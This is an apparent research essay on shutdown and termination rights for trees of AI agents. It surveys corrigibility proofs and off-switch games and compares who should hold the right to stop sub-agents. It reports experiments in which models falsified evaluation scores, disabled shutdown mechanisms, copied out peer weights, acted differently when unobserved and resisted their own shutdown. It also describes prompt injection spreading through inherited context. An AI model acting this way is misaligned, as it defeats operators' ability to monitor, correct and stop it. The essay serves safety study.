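Holtman proposes a safety layer that changes an existing agent's utility function. Holtman claims that the resulting agents meet all five conditions and have an incentive to protect the key parts of the layer. In the model, an agent can create a sub-agent that it operates remotely by sending commands, or one that acts independently and is treated as part of the physical world. When the parent shuts down and stops sending commands, a remotely operated sub-agent has nothing to do, but an independent one keeps acting. The proofs cover a large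 set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman warns that other universes may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. Holtman also reports later finding an agent that provably meets all the conditions but is still less corrigible than people would like.

### Carey's faulty value learners

Value learning offers another reason for an agent to accept shutdown. A value learner doesn't know exactly what a person wants and treats instructions as evidence about it. A command to stop suggests that stopping would be better, so the agent has a reason to obey. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the agent's model of human values contains a mistake. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a common model of value learning.)

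In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 point to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ points. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 points or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty agent always takes the risky action. The human therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the human's average score is negative.

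Giving this agent the option to shut down does not change the outcome, because the faulty version ignores the instruction. Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down on command, which raises the human's expected score to 0.9 points. But if the agent can complete its task by a route that avoids the button, the faulty version takes that route and the loss recurs.

Carey next adds a deliberately naive form of utility indifference, which compensates the agent only once it reaches the point where the button works. The agent then lets itself be shut down if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if doing so would bring a small gain, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to another use. The same game can represent an agent deciding whether to remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. Carey concludes that this form of indifference also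 fails to make agents preserve shutdown in their sub-agents.

The example shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Carey concludes from it that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent should also have some incentive to keep the module. In a tree of agents, every child would need a working copy. A harness that installed the module in each new agent would be safer than one that left the job to the parent, since a parent with a faulty goal might leave it out.

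### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt avoid the loophole in the fourth condition by changing what counts as a shutdown. Their model has five steps:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The agent makes a first decision (D₁). The human then decides whether to request a shutdown (H), and the agent decides how to respond (D₂). S records whether the system has shut down, and U is the value of the outcome to the human. The system counts as shut down only if all its sub-agents have stopped too. D₂ and S are separate so the model can represent an agent that tries to obey but fails because at D₁ it created a sub-agent that won't stop.

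An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests a shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human requests a shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse in expectation.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down never leaves the human worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline of zero.

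Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting these requirements has non-negative expected value for the human. The requirements include caution because an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if a tree of agents has taken over an electricity network, stopping all of them might do so much damage that a sensible operator wouldn't ask for it.

Obedience with probability 1 is a demanding standard for a large tree. If each of 50 sub-agents independently stopped 99.9% of the time, all 50 would stop only about 95% of the time. Carey and Everitt defend the strict standard, arguing that even an occasional failure leaves some situations in which the human loses control.

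They also compare utility indifference with a later method, causal indifference. A causally indifferent agent plans for two cases, one in which the human requests a shutdown and one in which the human doesn't, and it ignores its own influence on which case occurs. It maximises the sum of its expected scores:

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

The word "do" means that the model sets the human's choice from outside. Suppose A loses 1,000 points if anything is still running after a shutdown request. The unstoppable version of B brings A 100 points without a request and −1,000 with one, for a total of −900. The stoppable version brings 99 and 0, for a total of 99. A now has a good reason to give up one point and build the stoppable version.

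Causal indifference therefore gives an agent an incentive not to create sub-agents that resist shutdown, if the agent has some way to keep the whole system stoppable. But it gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed, so it may fail the vigilance requirement. If B were doing harm without the operator's knowledge, B's stop mechanism would work, but nobody would know to use it.

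Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that imposes all three requirements directly, but they object that checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. A designer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

### Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's narrower problem

The definition in philosopher Elliott Thornley's influential 2024 version of the shutdown problem doesn't mention created agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

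Thornley proves a theorem about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The theorem rests on six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't object to manipulating the button as such. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

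One solution, proposed by Thornley, is to build agents that lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is one possible course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent still tries to do well among trajectories of equal length, but it has no reason to hasten or delay its shutdown.

If an agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, whether this extends to the agents it creates depends on whose running time counts. Suppose A will run for five hours whatever it does, and can leave behind a child, B, that works for another week. If only A's running time counts, both trajectories last five hours, and A may well prefer the one in which B gets more of the task done. A can then build a child that nobody can stop, even if A has no interest in its own survival. If B's running time also counts, the trajectories have different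 lengths and A has no preference between them, but then A has no reason to start a helper to finish a job after A ends.

Thorstad's June 2026 paper narrows the problem further, to situations in which an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. In those situations, the agent should shut down on request and not try to prevent the request. The request need not involve a button, and the agent may encourage people to shut it down, which Thornley's version forbids.

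Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting shutdown to be difficult are incomplete. Staying in operation helps with many goals, but a catastrophe would hinder many goals too, so a general drive for self-preservation doesn't show that agents would resist a shutdown that prevents a catastrophe. Thorstad also argues that existing solutions make agents perform worse, which is called a "safety tax."

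These arguments provide little reassurance about trees of agents, because Thorstad explicitly sets aside the need to preserve shutdown as a system evolves. An agent could meet the narrower definition by stopping promptly, even if a child it had started earlier continued the dangerous work. The safety tax still applies, since a parent that must make every child stoppable incurs the tax for each one.

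### Nayebi's five utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes the creation of agents in its model. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the work as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple model of an agent that can let a person switch it off.

In each round of the game, the agent can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. One possible action, spawn(θ), starts a new agent, where θ is whatever determines the new agent's behaviour, such as its source code, model weights or prompt. The model keeps a list of all active sub-agents.

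An agent is corrigible in this model if it meets four conditions. C1 requires shutdown whenever the agent or the person chooses it. C2 forbids interference with the off switch and any action that would reduce human control more than doing nothing would. C3 requires every spawned agent to satisfy C1, C2 and C3 in all future rounds. C4 requires the agent to pursue its task within these limits.

To achieve this, Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities, in order of priority:

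| Utility | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| U₂, switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, caution | A penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved |
| U₅, task | The ordinary task reward, which can't exceed a fixed limit B |

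The agent's score in each round is α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights that fall from α₁ to α₅. The gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain in task reward makes up for acting without approval, lying or taking an avoidable irreversible step. In a single round, for example, an agent that replaces an unapproved action with waiting gains at least the margin

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

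which is positive by design. An agent that acts without approval is therefore not maximising its score. The margins Δ₂ and Δ₃ do the same for lying and for irreversible steps.

This gives people close control over spawning, because an agent with these utilities waits for approval before every action, including creating another agent. The 36-agent tree in Ke's trial of Quine would have needed at least 35 approvals for spawning and many more for the agents' other work. That is far more than an operator would read closely.

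### Theorem 3 and inherited values

Theorem 3 extends the argument to T rounds and to agents that learn their utilities imperfectly. Rewards in later rounds count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The probability that the agent ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

ε_γ · C_Δ · C(T,1/γ)

The first term, ε_γ, combines the errors in the agent's learned utilities and in its planning. C_Δ is smaller when the margins are larger. The last term is

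C(T,1/γ) = 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

It grows with the number of rounds because a mistake in a late round lowers the agent's discounted score only slightly. So an agent that is nearly optimal overall may still be quite likely to make a late mistake.

C3 holds because Nayebi defines the spawn action so that each new agent inherits the five utilities. The theorem therefore assumes this inheritance and does not show that a parent's own incentives would lead it to create corrigible children, which was the goal in the 2015 paper. The definition is reasonable as an instruction to an engineer, who could build a harness that copies the utilities into every child. But it has no direct equivalent in current systems, where a parent typically starts a child by writing a prompt and has no separate list of utilities to pass on.

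Even with perfect inheritance, the theorem doesn't fully cover a tree of agents, because it counts only the original agent's failures. If each of 36 agents had the same small probability of failing, the probability that at least one failed could be up to 36 times as large. The model also freezes completely once either side chooses shutdown, so it can't represent orphans, the agents for which an operator would most want a termination right.

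### How far ahead the agent can look

The theorem also requires each of the three margins to exceed

ε₀ = 2·B_max·γ/(1−γ)

where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is an upper limit on the score in one round. The proceedings version, published in February 2026, keeps this assumption. The calculation below is this text's own, not Nayebi's, and shows that the assumption is very restrictive.

Start with Δ₃. Even in the most favourable case it equals α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄. If Δ₃ exceeds ε₀, then

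α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1−γ)

and γ must be below 1/9.

Also requiring Δ₁ to exceed ε₀ lowers the limit on γ, because α₁ must then be greater than 1.5α₄ + 0.5ε₀. This makes B_max greater than 4.5α₄ + 0.5ε₀, which is more than 5ε₀ because α₄ is greater than ε₀. Substituting this into the definition of ε₀ gives 10γ/(1−γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/11.

The theorem requires γ to be less than 1/11, so for ten rounds the factor C(T,1/γ) is always above 2,593,742,460. To guarantee a failure probability below 100%, the combined error ε_γ would have to be less than about 0.4 billionths of α₄. No method of learning utilities from data comes near that precision.

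An earlier version of the paper, which includes the proofs, gives a limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case. Nayebi reaches it by increasing α₄ to widen Δ₃, but the other weights must stay above α₄, and increasing them raises ε₀. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping the task reward wouldn't help, because the limit of 1/11 applies even when the task reward is negligible.

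With γ below 1/11, a reward in the next round counts for less than a tenth of one now, and a reward two rounds away for less than a hundredth. Such an agent barely plans ahead, but a parent usually spawns a child for results that arrive several steps later. The theorem does not cover more far-sighted agents, though one with the same five utilities might still behave well. A proof with a less pessimistic estimate of later rewards could cover more agents.

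The theorem's other guarantees are weak too. One concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). Over ten rounds without a failure, the formula allows an almost 99% chance that the meter passes the halfway point. Another is that the agent will benefit people overall, but the formula ensures this only if the agent makes no errors and every round brings the maximum possible task utility.

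### Checking a child before it starts

An attacker might overwrite the inherited utilities, or a parent might start a child without them. The operator would then want to check whether the child could ever violate the conditions. Nayebi proves that no program can perform this check correctly for every possible agent and environment.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this for all programs. Suppose a perfect safety checker existed. For any program P, one could build an agent that runs P, does nothing else until P finishes, and then commits a violation. This agent is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

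Many useful checks remain possible despite this result. An operator may be able to prove that one child is safe, or allow only children of a simple, well-understood kind. Nayebi also suggests accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on incentives, detection and response. A termination right would be part of the response when a child that passed its checks still misbehaves.

A verifier can also check an agent over only a fixed number of steps, H, by running it in its environment many times and looking for violations within those steps. Nayebi shows that this takes a manageable amount of computing time and needn't reveal private data or model weights. But the check can't rule out that a child agent will ignore a shutdown command at step H + 1.

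The safety test in the earlier version's proof is also weaker than the paper's definition of safety. The paper defines an agent as safe only if its probability of a violation within H steps is zero, but an agent passes the test if its estimated frequency of violations is below a quarter. A child that ignored shutdown in one run out of a hundred would usually pass. An operator about to start hundreds of copies of that child would need a much stricter test.

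### Corrigible descendants, a shutdown button and a lineage right

These proposals and a lineage-based termination right assign responsibility for stopping an agent to different parties. The table compares them for a parent agent and its descendants.

| | Corrigible descendants | Human shutdown button | Lineage right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The parent, by building agents that accept shutdown; later a person, by requesting it | A person | An ancestor of the agent |
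| What must be true of the descendant | It accepts shutdown, doesn't undermine it, and creates only agents that do the same | The button reaches it, and it can't or won't block the signal | The record shows its ancestry, and the ancestor's stop command works on it |
| If the parent is misaligned | It may create descendants that resist shutdown | It may create descendants that the button doesn't reach | It may leave harmful descendants running or stop useful ones |
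| If the parent is already off | Descendants still accept shutdown, but someone has to request it | The button works if its signal doesn't pass through the parent | Only another ancestor with the right can act; under the direct-parent rule, there is none |

A misaligned parent is a problem under every approach, but the damage occurs at different times. If the approach relies on corrigible descendants, the parent does the damage when it creates a child, and the defect can spread to everything the child creates. A lineage right can fail much later, because a parent that built a fully stoppable child may decline to stop it. A person with a working shutdown button can then step in if they know about the child.

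A forced stop such as SIGKILL needs no cooperation from the child. But if the harness only sends the child a request to stop, the child has to accept its ancestor's authority as well as a person's, which the 2015 conditions don't require. Designers would then have to decide what the child should do when the two disagree, for instance when its parent tells it to stop and the operator has told it to finish the job.

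## Would an agent use its right to stop its descendants?

A parent agent with a termination right and a working stop command still has to decide when to use it. If it shares the operator's goals and knows what the child is doing, it will often decide as the operator would. But if the child's work helps the parent's own task, the parent may leave it running even if the child is harming the operator. Several experiments have found that AI models protect other models from shutdown, but none of them tested models that had created the ones they protected.

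### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a shutdown decision involving a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U exactly. It has the same three options as in Nayebi's version. Acting at once bypasses the off switch and yields U, switching itself off yields 0, and waiting lets the human choose between those two outcomes. The robot aims to get the best result for the human.

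Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once yields 4 points on average. A rational human who knows the true value will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting yields 7. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and its next best option, here 3 points. In general it is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

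where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

The result depends on the human choosing well. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting yields 5 points and is still better than acting. At 30%, waiting and acting are equally good, and above that the robot serves the human better by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

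The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The assistant gets the code for the job from another agent, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

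| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which yields 1 point on average. The pair can get 1.75 points if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. So an assistant that fully shares a rational human's goals may still do best by sometimes bypassing the switch.

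### The parent in the human's place

The theorem still holds if the child takes the robot's role and its parent holds the switch. A child that serves its parent's goal, but isn't sure what that goal requires, has a reason to let a rational and well-informed parent stop it. However, the game no longer includes the operator's interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second human to future work, and including an operator in addition to the parent is a similar complication.

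Suppose agent B has to get a program working by the evening, and its child D finds that the disk is full. D proposes to delete some old files, including customer records that the operator needs. The deletion is worth +5 to B's goal and −20 to the operator. D defers to B and waits for approval. B compares +5 with 0, the value of stopping D, and lets D continue. The operator loses 20 points even though both agents played the game correctly.

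B would stop D if it gave the operator's loss enough weight. If B counts each point the operator loses as w points of its own, it stops D when 5 − 20w is below zero, so w must be greater than 0.25. B may also lose work by stopping D, or need time to brief a replacement. If that loses B 3 points, w must be greater than 0.4. An agent that cares somewhat about its operator may therefore still leave a harmful child running when it is busy.

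Even a parent that fully shares the operator's goals needs to know what the child is doing. Suppose D is about to delete some files, which is worth 5 points to the operator if the files are unimportant and −20 if they aren't. B should stop D if it thinks the chance of harm is above 20%, or above 40% if stopping D loses the operator 5 points. If the true chance is 50% but D's report leads B to put it at 10%, B will allow the deletion, believing that it helps the operator.

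Garber and colleagues prove that a player who knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision alone. A parent rarely knows everything its child knows, because the child has read files the parent hasn't, though the parent knows more about the overall plan. The child could pass on everything it has seen and let the parent decide, but in practice it usually sends a summary. Garber and colleagues find that such limited communication never lowers the best score the two can reach, but can make the assistant defer less often. Better reporting from children is therefore useful, but it won't necessarily make them wait for approval more often.

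Both games also assume that the human can give feedback without using any time or resources. A parent agent, however, uses computing time and space in its own context to check its children's work, and each additional child requires more of both.

Nayebi's five-utility design, described in the previous section, avoids some of these difficulties because it rewards the agent for waiting regardless of what it or its overseer knows. But its guarantee that people benefit overall assumes that the overseer always switches the agent off when that would be better in expectation. That assumption is in doubt when the overseer is a parent agent. Nayebi also shows that a perfectly corrigible agent can still do harm on average, so a child agent's obedience doesn't make up for careless oversight by its parent.

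An unsure parent could refer the decision to the operator. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from its rewards when to act alone ("play") and when to "ask". A parent trained this way might ask about the customer records if it noticed that they mattered.

The right is most useful to the operator for routine clean-up, because a parent loses little by stopping a helper it no longer needs, and gains if the helper's computing time counts against the parent's own limit. The operator can rely on it much less when a child's harmful action helps the parent succeed.

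### When parent and child fail together

Parents can also miss harm because they make the same mistakes as their children. Suppose a child takes a harmful action in 10% of its tasks, and its parent fails to recognise such an action 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the parent misses a harmful action in 1% of tasks and catches nine out of ten. If they always coincide, it misses one in 10% of tasks and catches none. If the parent misses half of the child's harmful actions, harm goes unrecognised in 5% of tasks. An operator who tests parent and child separately would measure the same 10% failure rate for each in the first two cases.

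Agents in one lineage often run on the same model, and even different models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. This figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a parent would miss its child's error, but it does show that a second model is often a poor check on the first one's mistakes.

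Giving the child a model from another company may not help much. After Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 and 7 percentage points more often than other pairs on the two leaderboards. More accurate models also agreed more, whichever company had made them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, any wrong answer that matched its own counted as right. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the one used for marking, especially those from the same provider.

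Shared context may add to the problem. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a single model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found none when the model's answers were drawn independently, but did find them when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Answering benchmark questions is very different from supervising an agent, but a parent writes its child's prompt, so if B wrongly believes that the old files are spare copies, D probably starts with the same belief.

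Models also judge their own actions leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found this across ten models by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. When a model rated a code patch in a fresh context, it scored 0.99 at distinguishing working patches from faulty ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same response that produced it, and to 0.92 when it did so in a later turn. In one test, a model was five times more likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared as its own earlier work.

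Telling a model that the same model had written the code didn't by itself produce the bias, and the bias was weak or absent for work that came from elsewhere. A parent that receives its child's work as outside material should therefore judge that work more soundly than its own. But the parent's decision to start the child and its instructions to the child are its own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues didn't test whether a parent is slow to admit that it should never have started a child.

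Agents can also draw each other into misconduct. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of AI agents and notes that there is so far no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it. One possible explanation is that the agents were already misbehaving to some degree, and suggestions from other agents helped them justify it. A parent agent in that state would be a poor judge of whether its children should stop.

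### The peer-preservation study

The best-known evidence on whether models will act against other models comes from a working paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, published around the start of April 2026. They use "peer-preservation" to mean behaviour that keeps another AI model from being shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the researchers tested seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

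Each model worked as a "critic agent" at a fictional company. It had to assess another model's work, or manage a server that held the other model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. No one had instructed the critic to prevent this, but all seven models did so at significant rates. Some gave failing work a passing score, disabled the shutdown mechanism or moved the weights to safety. Some behaved properly only when they believed people were watching.

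At the high end, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the other model was one it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro moved the weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. An operator could see that refusal and give the job to someone else, but a falsified score would look like a completed check.

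The researchers varied the relationship between the two models. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication by other researchers, explains that the critic could find a record of past collaboration with a trust score out of 10. The score was 9.5 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. Protection was strongest for good peers, but all seven models gave some protection to bad ones. If the same holds in a lineage, a parent would be slowest to stop a child that has worked well for a long time, even if that child has since started to do harm.

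The researchers also compared how the critics treated their own shutdown with and without a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials without a peer and 31% with one. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports the same pattern in a separate experiment on four models. Adding a peer raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither experiment involved parents and children, but if an agent's children have a similar effect, creating them could make the parent harder to shut down.

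### Objections and a replication

One objection is that the wording of the instructions may have caused the behaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research which found that models' efforts to preserve themselves in earlier experiments came largely from prompts stressing the task's importance, and almost disappeared without such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, replies that its prompts contained no such language. That answers the specific objection, but an agent would not usually find a file with a trust score for each colleague, and finding one may lead a model to treat the relationship as relevant.

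Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) say the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. They also say the models may have been imitating the way people protect one another in their training data, which would make "loyalty" a misleading description. Co-author Yujin Potter answers that the name describes an outcome and that the researchers never claimed a genuine motive. Song told Kahn that the researchers don't know the cause. Their possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm from safety training, and a real preference for preservation.

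For an operator, the result is the same whatever the parent's motive: a child that should have stopped keeps running. The motive matters more for predicting when this will happen. If the models were acting out a story about a threatened colleague, they might not behave the same way in a dull maintenance job. Some evidence suggests that they might, because Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently moved another model's weights when the researchers ran the scenario in two harnesses that companies use for real work, although the scenario was still invented.

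The replication covers five of the original models. It confirms that models protect better peers more in most scenarios, but it does not confirm the size of the effect. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had altered the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore best read as a single measurement of one version of the model in one scenario.

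The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. This is evidence against special solidarity among AI models and fits better with a general reluctance to cause apparent harm. Though it may be welcome in a model that assesses people, this reluctance is a drawback in an agent whose job includes shutting down other agents.

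More reasoning didn't reliably reduce protection, which rose with reasoning effort for Gemini 3 Flash and fell for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts that showed misconduct, the model's written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification for going ahead. Another model classified the transcripts, so the exact figure is uncertain. If it's roughly right, clearer instructions alone may not change the behavior.

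### No test with an agent's own child

No published experiment appears to have required an agent to stop its own sub-agent or a copy of itself. The closest is one of the Berkeley study's six scenarios, in which the critic was told to shut down the other model if that model's work failed, and had a tool to do so. But the critic hadn't created the other model, and the published score measures how much the critic's behaviour changed when it thought nobody was watching, not how often it used the tool.

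Yang's experiment also asked models to decide on a peer's shutdown, and not all of them were reluctant. Yang sorts the four models into three profiles: strategic override, refusal on moral grounds and full compliance.

A study of autonomous agents by Bau Lab (2026) describes a related case. Someone who owned neither of two agents told them to keep answering each other's messages. After about an hour, both agents ended the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. They could evidently stop something that had become pointless, but each agent ended only its own jobs, and no other agent lost anything.

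The peer-preservation results could overstate a parent's reluctance, because shutdown in those scenarios often meant deleting a model's weights or permanently taking it out of service, while ending a child usually closes only one instance. The results could also understate that reluctance, since a parent depends on its child's work in a way that a critic doesn't. A direct test would check whether a parent stops a child whose work helps the parent but harms the operator, and whether it stops an unrelated agent in the same position.

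### Stopping descendants too readily

A parent can also make the opposite mistake and stop children that are doing useful work. This is hard to avoid when few children misbehave. Suppose 20 children out of 1,000 are about to do harm, and parents judge each child correctly 90% of the time. The parents will stop 18 of the 20 harmful children, but also 98 of the 980 harmless ones. With the values used earlier, stopping the harmful children saves the operator 18 × 20 = 360 points and stopping the harmless ones loses 98 × 5 = 490, so the operator ends up 130 points worse off than if the parents had stopped none.

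In this example, only about 16% of the children that look harmful are harmful, below the 20% at which stopping them becomes worthwhile. A parent with this level of accuracy should investigate further before it terminates a child. The ability to suspend a child and resume it later would help, because a mistaken pause does much less harm than losing the child's work.

A parent weaker than its child may make this mistake systematically. In the marking experiment by Kim and colleagues, each model underrated those more accurate than itself, because it couldn't recognise a right answer to a question it had got wrong. A cheap orchestrator supervising a stronger specialist could likewise end correct work because it can't follow the specialist's reasoning.

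Frequent mistaken stops also weaken the child's reason to cooperate. In the first example of the off-switch game, waiting for the human's decision stopped being worthwhile for the robot once the human chose wrongly more than 30% of the time. The same calculation applies to a child that wants its parent's task to succeed but has an erratic parent. Overuse can therefore encourage children to avoid oversight, which weakens the right whenever a stop needs the child's cooperation.

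Conflicting goals can make agents too willing to stop others. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which three groups of Claude agents had to convert the same system into different programming languages. The groups got in each other's way and began attacking one another to secure space to work in. These agents were rivals, not parents and children, but the same kind of model that protects another agent in one setting may act against an agent that blocks its task. Peer-preservation therefore doesn't guarantee that a parent will spare a child that gets in its way.

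A child that disagrees with its parent is the most likely to get in the parent's way. Suppose B starts D to check its work, and D finds a serious flaw. Reporting the flaw sets B's goal back 5 points, because B will miss its deadline, but saves the operator 20. The signs are reversed from the earlier example, so a parent that follows only its own goal now stops a child it should keep. D may be able to change B's mind if B doesn't stop it first. Burton reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that lower-status agents could sometimes persuade others.

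Selective stopping can also mislead the operator. Suppose a plan is flawed and each of five independent checkers has a 60% chance of noticing. The chance that all five miss the flaw is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so five approvals would normally be strong evidence that the plan is sound. But if B stops every checker that objects and starts another until it has five approvals, the operator will see five approvals however bad the plan is. A harness can prevent this by sending each checker's findings to a log that B can't edit, so the operator can read an objection even after B has stopped the checker that raised it.

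## Who should hold the right to terminate?

An agent's ancestors can react quickly and know what its work is for, but they may gain from keeping a harmful agent running or ending a useful one. People react slowly and know less about each task, but they answer for the consequences. A sensible arrangement lets agents stop their descendants and lets people stop any agent, with no agent able to override a person's stop.

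### Five holders compared

In the tree used earlier, A started B and C, B started D, and D started E. The right to stop E could belong to its direct parent (D), to every ancestor (D, B and A) or to the root (A). It could also belong to an independent service, a program outside the tree that acts on fixed rules or on alarms from monitoring software, as OpenAI's Control Room can. Or it could belong to the operator or another human authority, such as a regulator. In the table, each candidate is the only holder, and "compromised" means that an attacker controls the holder.

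| Holder | Holder is busy or dead | Holder is compromised | Two holders disagree | Target monitors the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct parent | Nobody can stop E | The attacker can end D's children | There is only one holder | D can end its own monitor |
| Every ancestor | Another ancestor can act | One compromised ancestor is enough to end E | The system needs a rule of precedence | Any ancestor can end a monitor below it |
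| Root | Nobody can stop E | The attacker can end the whole tree | There is only one holder | A can end any monitor inside the tree |
| Independent service | Nobody can stop E without a backup service | The attacker can end every agent the service covers | Two services need a rule of precedence | The service can end a monitor that checks it |
| Operator or other human authority | A colleague can act, if one is on duty | The attacker can end every agent | The organisation's chain of command decides | The operator can end a monitor that checks its staff |

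### Unavailable and compromised holders

An agent can be unavailable without having crashed. For example, D might read no messages until a long test finishes. The any-ancestor rule helps because another ancestor can stop an agent when its parent is unavailable. If each of E's three ancestors is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, the share of time when no agent in the tree can stop E is 10% under the direct-parent rule and 0.1% under the any-ancestor rule.

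Extra holders also give an attacker more ways to end E. If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given agent, the chance of controlling an agent with the right to stop E is 1% with one holder and about 3% with three. The added risk is worth accepting if E can make payments, because failing to stop E when necessary could do far more damage than stopping it wrongly. It may not be worth accepting if E is running a slow, compute-intensive calculation that can't harm anyone.

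Both calculations assume that the ancestors fail independently, but they may not. Cai and colleagues examine prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction. If every parent copies its full context into each new child, an instruction planted in the root's context reaches every descendant created afterwards. Deleting it from the parent later doesn't remove it from children that already have it. The same text could then compromise D, B and A, and three holders would be no safer than one. The operator needs a holder outside the tree that hasn't read that text.

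Giving the termination right to a holder outside the agent tree concentrates power. Anyone who takes over the termination service or steals an administrator's password can end every agent, or prevent anyone from ending them. The operator can reduce the risk by letting one authorised person stop the tree but requiring two to restart it. This keeps emergency stops fast, though an attacker with one stolen password could still interrupt all the work.

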